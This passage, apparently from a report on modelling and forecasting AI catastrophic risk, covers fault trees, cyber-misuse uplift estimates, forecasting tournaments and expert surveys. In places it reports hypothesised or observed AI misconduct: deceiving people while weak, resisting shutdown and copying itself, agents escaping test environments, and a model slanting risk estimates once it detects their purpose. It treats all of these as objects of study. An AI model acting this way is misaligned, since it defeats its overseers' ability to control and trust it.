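Baum and colleagues also put illustrative numbers into ASI-PATH, based on a dispute between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Neither man had supplied any figures, so Baum and colleagues estimated what each side's arguments implied for three of the six conditions. They set the other three to 1 for convenience.

Bostrom warns that an AI might behave well while it is weak and turn on people once it is strong. Goertzel thinks a badly motivated AI would reveal its motives before it learned to deceive anyone. Bostrom also thinks it would be very difficult to give an AI human values, and he expects an AI to protect whatever goals it has. Goertzel is more hopeful about teaching values, and he suspects that superintelligent minds would converge on similar ones.

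| Condition | Bostrom's arguments | Goertzel's arguments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Human attempts at safe goals fail | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Product | 0.51 | 0.10 | 5.1 |

Baum and colleagues then weighted the arguments by how convincing they found them. They mostly sided with Goertzel on the first two conditions and with Bostrom on the third, and arrived at a probability of about 25 per cent. This figure is very unreliable as a forecast. They said that they had made the estimates with little effort, that some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude, and that both Goertzel and Bostrom might be mistaken. They also thought the creation of a seed AI was far from certain, so setting its probability at 1 inflated the result.

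The ratios are more useful. On these figures, the two men's dispute about whether people can give an AI safe goals accounts for the largest share of the gap between them, and their dispute about deceptive AI for very little. A research funder could therefore do more to settle the disagreement by supporting work on that first question.

Barrett and Baum (2017), in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management*, a companion chapter to their ASI-PATH paper, describe a more formal way to combine estimates. Each expert expresses a judgement as *y* occurrences in *n* trials, as though reporting past cases. In the standard version of this method, the analyst adds up the occurrences and the trials:

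pooled probability = (y₁ + y₂) ÷ (n₁ + n₂)

If one expert says "1 in 10" and another says "1 in 100", the pooled figure is 2 in 110, or 1.8 per cent, while a plain average would be 5.5 per cent. The pooled figure is lower because the rule treats 100 trials as ten times as much evidence as 10. If the first expert had said "10 in 100", which is the same probability, the pooled figure would have been 11 in 200, or 5.5 per cent. The rule therefore makes sense only if the experts choose *n* to show how much evidence they have. An expert who says "1 in 100" just to mean "unlikely" gets ten times the influence for no good reason.

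The analyst can also give more weight to an expert who seems more credible. Counting the first expert five times, for instance, produces 6 in 150, or 4 per cent.

Barrett and Baum, like Morgan, warn against pooling estimates from experts who start from different assumptions. Suppose the "1 in 10" expert expects someone to build a superintelligence soon and doubts that anyone could contain it, while the "1 in 100" expert thinks nobody will manage to build one. A government should spend heavily on containment if the first expert is right, but should probably spend the money on something else if the second is. An official who sees only "2 in 110" cannot tell that the experts disagree about whether anyone will build a superintelligence.

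They also suggest having AI experts decide which steps belong in the model and having specialists in technological forecasting estimate how long each step takes and what it costs.

### The method of December 2025

Barrett and Baum based their tree on published arguments about hypothetical machines. By late 2025, researchers had many AI test results, and criminals were already using AI in cyberattacks. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Steve Barrett and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a research organisation, used this evidence in a method for estimating how much damage AI adds. Steve Barrett is a different person from Anthony Barrett, Baum's co-author. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

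The analysts first chose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Standard lists of attackers, targets and attack types produce 560 combinations. The analysts removed unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military targets, and consulted four cybersecurity specialists about the rest. The final nine scenarios ranged from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states.

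They then divide each scenario into four parameters:

expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

They further break down the probability of a successful attack by step, using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. As in the fault tree, each step's probability is conditional on success in the step before. The finer detail makes it easier to see which step limits attackers. But experts may picture different versions of the same step, so their combined estimates may describe an attack that nobody could carry out.

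Murray and colleagues next estimated each parameter for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI, relying on records of past attacks and on specialist reviewers. To check the reviewing, they sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. He objected to all three, which is reassuring, though they tested only one reviewer.

Evidence about AI comes from *benchmarks*, standard sets of tasks that researchers use to score models. The cyber study used two. Cybench has 40 puzzles of the kind found in hacking competitions, and BountyBench is based on 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Neither measures how well an AI can trick an employee into revealing a password, although several of the study's scenarios depend on deceiving people.

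The analysts ask experts to estimate how a puzzle score relates to an amount of stolen money, because no formula converts one into the other. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to create a certain type of malicious software if a given puzzle were the hardest its AI could reliably solve. The experts answer for about five puzzles of increasing difficulty. Their answers form a curve, which the analysts can use to make an estimate when a new model gets a higher score.

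The experts follow the *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a variant of the Delphi method. Working alone, they first answer each question with a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. Letting them state their own confidence is meant to reduce the overconfidence that Morgan described. Unlike participants in a classic Delphi study, they then meet to discuss the answers, and afterwards they make a second estimate in private. In the cyber study, superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, led the discussion.

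The team approached 43 specialists, and nine accepted. The protocol called for about 50 estimates from each of them for a single scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. Nine scenarios would have required thousands of estimates in total, so the team also tried *simulated experts*. They instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, to answer as five invented specialists with different backgrounds, and asked one human specialist to look for implausible answers.

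In the last step, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each parameter from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible annual losses. Because each repetition uses only one expert's values, the computer never combines one expert's estimates about the attackers with another's estimates of the damage.

The *uplift* is the average loss with AI divided by the average loss without it. Small changes in several parameters can multiply into a large uplift. If AI increased the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the probability of success by 20 per cent each, and the damage per attack by 10 per cent, the uplift would be 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.1, or about 1.9, so losses would nearly double.

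### What the cyber models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues estimated that attackers with the best AI of October 2025 would cause more damage than attackers without it. The estimated increase was largest for amateur phishing. The estimates rose further for an AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks. In some scenarios AI increased the estimated damage mainly by producing more attacks, and in others by making each attack more likely to work or more costly to the victim.

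Both human and simulated experts estimated the risk in the ransomware scenario, and their results show how uncertain such figures are. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. Multiplying all the estimates together could make the two groups' figures for the increase in risk differ by more than a factor of ten.

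The human experts' results were also very uneven. A few enormous losses pulled their average above at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes, so an official who heard only the average would get a poor idea of what the experts thought was likely.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools of the time would hinder highly skilled attackers. They may be right, but the procedure also caused part of the fall. Some of the ranges for a world without AI were lopsided, and the simulated experts tended to replace them with narrower, more symmetrical ones, which lowered the average even where they saw little effect from AI. They also sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI that could solve harder tasks than for a weaker one, which makes no sense if the stronger AI can do everything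 the weaker one can.

Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that other experts could identify the specific figures they disputed. This is a good reason, and Barrett and Baum expected the same benefit from a tree without any numbers.

### What remains unsolved

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) lists the remaining obstacles to modeling AI risk, drawing on a workshop of 22 experts. Several co-authors, including Murray, also worked on the SaferAI models, so some of the paper's criticisms apply to their own work.

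The hardest problem is checking whether a model is right. Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with records of past floods, but nobody has records of AI catastrophes, and the models are meant to help prevent any. Researchers can still test parts of a model. For example, a model of cyber risk implies how much an AI's help will improve novices' hacking, and an experiment of the kind Vaccaro and colleagues want could measure this. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before such experiments are run. If a prediction proved accurate, that part of the model would deserve more trust, though the result would reveal little about how often criminals will attack.

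Parameters also depend on one another. An AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at hiding it too, but most current models treat their parameters as independent. A model with 5 parameters has 10 possible connections between pairs of them, and a model with 10 parameters has 45. Modelers would have to estimate each connection, and Jackson and colleagues point out that the additional guesswork may do more harm than leaving the connections out. The SaferAI models leave out one fairly obvious connection, which is that more criminals will try an attack if it is more likely to succeed.

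Another weakness is that analysts can model only a few scenarios, so workshop participants thought that many current methods produce something like a lower bound on risk. Models like SaferAI's usually include a *leak term*, a small probability that the event occurs by some route the analyst did not think of. In SaferAI's method, Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity, which adds to the problem. It in effect removes the "other" row that Kaplan and Garrick recommended and Barrett and Baum kept.

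The attackers and defenders in these models also don't adapt. Real defenders respond during an attack, and both sides change their habits from month to month. Jackson and colleagues want analysts to update a model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI, and not only on fixed dates. For example, the "best AI" in the cyber study was out of date within months.

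Simulated experts would make frequent updates affordable, but they rely on an AI model to estimate the danger of AI models. That model may share the blind spots of the systems it assesses, and a more capable one might slant its answers if it detected their purpose. The participants were still interested in simulated experts, because people who understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons are rare and expensive.

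Many participants preferred several rough models to a single elaborate one. Two models might give very different estimates of the annual damage but still rank two safeguards in the same order of effectiveness, and for many decisions an official needs only that ranking. Agreement between models is weaker evidence if they all rely on the same benchmarks or the same few experts.

Loss of control, the subject of ASI-PATH, remains the hardest risk to model. Researchers have no equivalent of the ATT&CK catalogue for it. Murray and colleagues believe their method could extend to it, but admit that there is no baseline without AI. An AI cannot escape human control in a world without AI, so the baseline risk is zero, and analysts cannot calculate uplift by dividing by it. They would have to estimate the risk itself, as Baum and colleagues tried to do in 2017, and would have little more evidence than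 Baum's team had.

### Comparing an estimate with a limit

A regulator could use a risk model by setting a *risk threshold*, the highest level of risk it will accept. American aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies have so far mostly set *capability thresholds*, which commit them to extra safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. Capability thresholds are easier to test, but they don't establish how much harm would follow or whether the safeguards are adequate.

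Murray and colleagues explain how a risk threshold might work. Suppose a regulator accepts at most a 1 per cent chance per year that AI-assisted cyberattacks cause more than $1 billion of damage. Analysts first judge how much of the total risk their scenarios represent. If it is about a fifth, they might allow those scenarios a fifth of the limit, or 0.2 per cent. They then work out how effective safeguards must be to keep the estimated risk from those scenarios below 0.2 per cent, and test whether the company's safeguards meet that standard. The one-fifth estimate affects the result as much as any other number, and it probably has the least evidence behind it.

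Laws do not yet specify every part of such a calculation. Jackson and colleagues report that California's law on frontier AI covers risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This sets a threshold for severity, but "plausibly" does not specify a probability. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the most advanced models to model risks with "state of the art" methods, but does not define those methods.

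The audience for these risk models has changed since Barrett and Baum addressed ASI-PATH to anyone who might oversee, fund or build superintelligence. A grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, paid for part of their work. By 2026 regulators were asking companies for this kind of analysis, while the researchers who had produced the most detailed numbers were advising people not to base decisions on them.

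Jackson and colleagues think that an organisation that helps a company with its model should not later audit it. Some workshop participants wanted developers to produce the basic risk models and outsiders to challenge them with independent information. The outsiders would need many details, some of which could help an attacker, so the participants favoured publishing the general findings and giving the rest only to trusted technical bodies.

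If a model covers only some of the ways things could go wrong, an estimate above the limit still gives the regulator a strong reason to act, provided the figures for those pathways are sound. If the estimate is below the limit, the company has not yet shown that its AI is safe enough, because the risk from the missing pathways could push the total above the limit.

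## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

A risk model takes months to build, and its total depends on which scenarios the analysts include. Some forecasting researchers instead ask people directly for the probability of the whole catastrophe and reward them for thinking hard about it. Since 2022, this method and similar surveys have produced figures for AI that range from a fraction of 1 per cent to more than 20 per cent. The panels had different kinds of members and, at least as importantly, used very different definitions of a catastrophe.

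### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The other 80 were experts, 32 of them on AI and the rest on biology, nuclear weapons, climate or long-run risks to humanity in general.

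Participants first forecast alone, then in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally with another team's forecasts and arguments in front of them. Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, so most of the prize money rewarded other things, according to Alexander (2023) in *The Extinction Tournament*. Participants could win by predicting smaller events on the way to a disaster, such as a limited nuclear exchange, by guessing what other people would answer, or by writing arguments that persuaded others. The organisers rewarded persuasion because they wanted to see whether either group could change the other's mind.

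The median AI expert put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent, about an eighth as much. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these medians:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
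| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Members of each group disagreed enormously, which the medians do not show. Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero probability of extinction by 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. Excluding two outliers, the AI experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty.

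The wording of a question can also greatly change estimates of such small probabilities. When the institute asked members of the public for the percentage chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, the median answer was 5 per cent. When it asked for odds instead, and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median fell to 1 in 30 million. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities, so their answers would probably change less, but the tournament did not test this.

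In the teams' written summaries, sceptical forecasters argued that it would be extremely hard for an AI to kill everyone, because millions of people live in remote places, the AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them, and people would defend themselves. The more worried forecasters listed ways an AI might do it, including engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and pointed out that it might need to succeed only once. Participants also disagreed about whether people would give AI control of critical systems. Some thought people would consider this too risky, while others thought it would be too efficient to resist.

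Both groups nevertheless gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats. Superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as one caused by AI. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI risk as underfunded. A low probability alone is not enough reason for a government to spend less, because the right amount also depends on what others already spend and how much good the money would do.

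### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

Organisers of ordinary forecasting contests score people against what happened. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 0.8 to an event that then happened scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and someone who gave it 0.3 scores 0.49. Organisers cannot use this method to award prizes now for forecasts about events in 2100.

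For questions beyond 2030, the institute used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which the organiser splits forecasters with strong records into two teams and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If you expect the other team to research the question properly, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the right answer yourself.

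Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say 0 without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these outcomes is stable, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. But suppose everyone knows that one of the three always does the modelling, and expects that anyone who does it will arrive at the same number. The other two can then win only by doing it too, so agreeing on 0 or 100 million is no longer stable. This is why their method calls for forecasters with good records.

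Reciprocal scoring also gives forecasters a reason to ignore information that only they have. A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language may ignore it if the other team is unlikely to have seen it. The proposed remedy is to use large teams. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent.

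In a randomised test on questions with known answers, people under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as people scored against real outcomes, and both groups beat people who had neither incentive. Researchers cannot yet run that test on forecasts for 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed reciprocal scoring for such questions, but calls it a "silver standard" and advises treating measures of this kind warily.

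Participants in the tournament gave their own probabilities and separately predicted what experts and superforecasters would say. Those who best predicted others' answers were less worried about AI. The top fifth of superforecasters put extinction by 2100 at 0.088 per cent, and the top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24 per cent, less than a tenth of the median for all AI experts. This is weak evidence that the lower estimates are better, because the top fifth of AI experts was only five people, and superforecasters had higher scores only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small community who spend a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so they may have already known their friends' opinions.

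### The follow-up with sceptics and worriers

Four months of argument barely changed either group's views. Some readers of the results, including Alexander, suspected that participants had lacked the time to absorb unfamiliar arguments while answering dozens of other questions. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 by bringing together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the result.

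Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were all specialists. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting, and arguing online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years.

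| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even the drop from 25 to 20 per cent had little to do with the sceptics. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. One was misunderstanding, which seemed unlikely because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Another was that the two groups expected different things to happen in the next few years, in which case events would soon show who was right. To test this, participants looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their estimates the most, most of which had a deadline of 2030.

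One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations, while its absence would reassure the concerned group, because years of progress would have passed without the abilities they feared. Yet on average the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 per cent. The AI agents that escaped their testing environments in 2026 are relevant to this question, though an escape alone doesn't show that an AI can copy itself and resist shutdown.

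The arithmetic of a crux shows why even a good one may change little. Suppose a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25 per cent thinks of a reassuring event that has a one-in-five chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate falls to 6.2 per cent. If it does not, her estimate rises to 29.7 per cent. The average of the two is where she started:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%.

So four times out of five her estimate moves away from the sceptics' by less than five points. For at least half the participants in each group, the best question was roughly this informative or more so.

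The groups' long-term expectations explained much more. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the median concerned participant put it at 40 per cent. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

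The two groups disagreed because they used different *reference classes*, the sets of past cases from which forecasters estimate the probability of a new case. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Events before 2030 are unlikely to show which reference class was the right one.

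Some of the sceptics objected to being described as unworried. One argued that a 1 per cent chance that 60 per cent of humanity would die called for the same policy as a 25 per cent chance, because both were "too damn high". A government that agreed would not need to settle the dispute before acting.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the tournament results, offer a less flattering explanation of why participants did not change their minds. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. They report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. The overestimate suggests bias, but the extreme long-range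 forecasts are weaker evidence, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous only in a few decades would make the same forecasts.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. These are the probabilities that each group had given to the results that then occurred:

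| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts' forecasts on the four AI questions were more accurate than the superforecasters', but this gives only limited support to their view of extinction. All four questions measured progress in the same technology over the same three years, so one wrong belief about its pace could make all four answers wrong. On climate technology, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million,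 and the true figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but this made their forecasts more accurate only on AI.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Their accuracy on these short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of existential risk, so an official can't resolve the dispute by listening to whoever has forecast best so far.

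The superforecasters' mistake about AI progress counts against their long-term figure, by their own reasoning. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI, meaning here AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 per cent to 1 per cent, and the AI experts' rose from 2 per cent to 6 per cent. If everyone agreed that AGI was coming soon, both groups would be more worried, but most of the disagreement would remain.

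The next large set of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its estimates are old. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a standing panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project, which will run for three years and uses monthly surveys to record what these groups believe about AI and why. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains that the eighth survey repeated a question from the first, which let researchers see for the first time how the panel's opinion had changed.

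The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered catastrophic risk. One question concerned an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Panellists answered it under two scenarios for 2030, one of slow progress, in which AI is still only a capable assistant, and one of rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

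| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by about five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030. Under rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all such catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with roughly 30 per cent under slow progress. Panellists on both sides of the argument said fast progress would leave less time to adapt. Some doubted that deaths would ever reach 10 per cent of humanity, because they expected smaller disasters to lead governments to act first.

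A government that slowed AI down might not cut the risk to a fifth, because worlds with rapid AI progress may differ from slow ones in other respects, such as how hard companies and countries are competing. The researchers who devised reciprocal scoring warned of a similar problem with mask mandates. A forecaster may expect more COVID-19 deaths in a world with a mandate, even if she is sure that masks save lives, because governments impose mandates when the epidemic is bad. The institute says only that comparing the fast and slow worlds partially identifies the added risk.

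The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent. The gap between experts and superforecasters that stood out in the tournament did not recur, and the superforecasters were slightly more worried. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

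Experts and superforecasters both saw an even chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The suspension did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models. Precise definitions like this make it possible to score a forecast, but a policy maker may care little whether a restriction comes before or after release.

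The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP* after readers found that it had misreported a question. The question asked panellists to predict other panellists' later judgements about AI progress, which is different from asking how likely they think that progress is.

### A million deaths or $100 billion

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, seems to contradict all this. For 18 of 24 types of AI risk, the experts' average probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years was at least 10 per cent.

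The researchers ran a three-round Delphi study from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three rounds. They found experts through a database of authors and conference attendees, recommendations from participants, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Applicants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance.

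Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each risk. The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for a future in which governments and companies carry on as they are, and once for a future in which they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

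| Risk | Catastrophe within five years, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive races between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

With mitigation, five risks stayed above 10 per cent: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. All 24 risks stayed at 5 per cent or more. The experts did not have to specify the mitigation, so each may have imagined different policies.

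The Delphi study and the tournament defined catastrophe differently, so these numbers can't be compared directly with the much lower 0.35 per cent probability that the tournament's AI experts gave a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe in the tournament meant the deaths of about 800 million people. The Delphi study counted anything that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something harder to measure, such as democracy or privacy.

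The $100 billion financial threshold is easy to reach. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes. At that rate, the total would pass $100 billion in about five years. An expert who expected AI to drive much of this crime, and who added up the losses over several years and countries, could rate the risk "catastrophic" without imagining a disaster. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after experts in a pilot test pointed out that some risks already caused more damage than that every year.

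The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel offers a way to check how much the threshold matters, because the same people answered questions with a high one and a low one. If an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage happens by 2050, its experts saw a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough probability of

62% × 25% ≈ 16%

by 2031. For the death of a tenth of humanity by 2030, the same panel gave between 0.08 and 1 per cent. Changing the definition of the harm therefore raised the answer at least fifteenfold, which takes it most of the way from the tournament's figures to those of the Delphi study.

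It doesn't explain everything, because the Delphi experts gave several risks a probability above 16 per cent each, even though a million deaths is a far higher threshold than 50. Their figures are also averages, while the tournament reported medians. If five experts answer 1, 2, 5, 30 and 60 per cent, the median is 5 per cent but the average is almost 20. People who specialise in a particular AI risk, or who volunteer for a survey about it, are also probably more worried than their peers, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge.

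The 18 risks can't be combined into a single total because the categories overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If the risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. The experts never estimated the total.

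The study is more useful as a ranking. The experts also judged that AI users and the wider public were the most exposed to harm, and that developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies were the most responsible for preventing it. This is both an estimate and a value judgement, and policy makers may reasonably make it themselves.

### Who is an expert on AI risk?

Each panel selected its experts differently, and the selection affected the answers. The tournament's organisers chose experts from hundreds of applicants based on their publications and work history. About 42 per cent of these experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and concern about extinction from AI is common in that movement. In the follow-up, staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and other effective altruists suggested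 the concerned participants. That was reasonable for a study of disagreement, but the concerned participants' estimate of 20 per cent does not represent the opinion of AI researchers in general.

Surveys of ordinary AI researchers have a different problem, because many of these researchers have not studied AI safety. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 replies. He asked how well they knew various ideas from machine learning and AI safety, including *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. It is one of the main reasons people give for expecting a loss of control. Of the respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of it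 or knew only the name.

Field found that the people least familiar with the AI safety literature were also the least concerned about AI risk. Their beliefs and those of the other respondents fell into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool that we can always switch off, and they tended to know little of the safety literature. People in the second expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation. They knew the safety literature better but were slightly less familiar with some technical parts of machine learning.

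This supports MIRI's old complaint that most AI researchers don't know the arguments about AGI's impact, but it does not show that learning the arguments makes people worried. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme on AI safety. The reply rate was also only 10 per cent, so those who answered may not resemble those who didn't.

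The level of concern that a survey finds depends on what it asks. In Field's survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate such risks. These figures total 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements.

Ericsson judges expertise by reliably better performance, and superforecasters meet that standard on questions about politics and economics over a year or two. AI specialists know more about the technology, and their forecasts of its recent progress were less wrong than the superforecasters', but nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes.

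AI systems could now serve on forecasting panels too. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, at far less cost than a team of superforecasters. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by an average of 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year earlier, the gap was about 20 points. Governments could use such systems to update hundreds of short-term forecasts every day. On extinction by 2100, AI forecasters have the same weakness as superforecasters, because both earned their track records on questions that resolved soon enough to score.

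## The dispute over using these probabilities in policy

The 2022 forecasting tournament produced two estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100: 3 per cent from AI experts and 0.38 per cent from superforecasters. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that nobody has a sound basis for such numbers, so governments should not restrict people because of them. They do not object to the forecasts as research or to companies using them privately.

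Supporters of forecasting reply that a government acts on some probability whether or not it states one. The dispute affects decisions such as whether to require testing of the most capable AI models before release.

### The duty to explain

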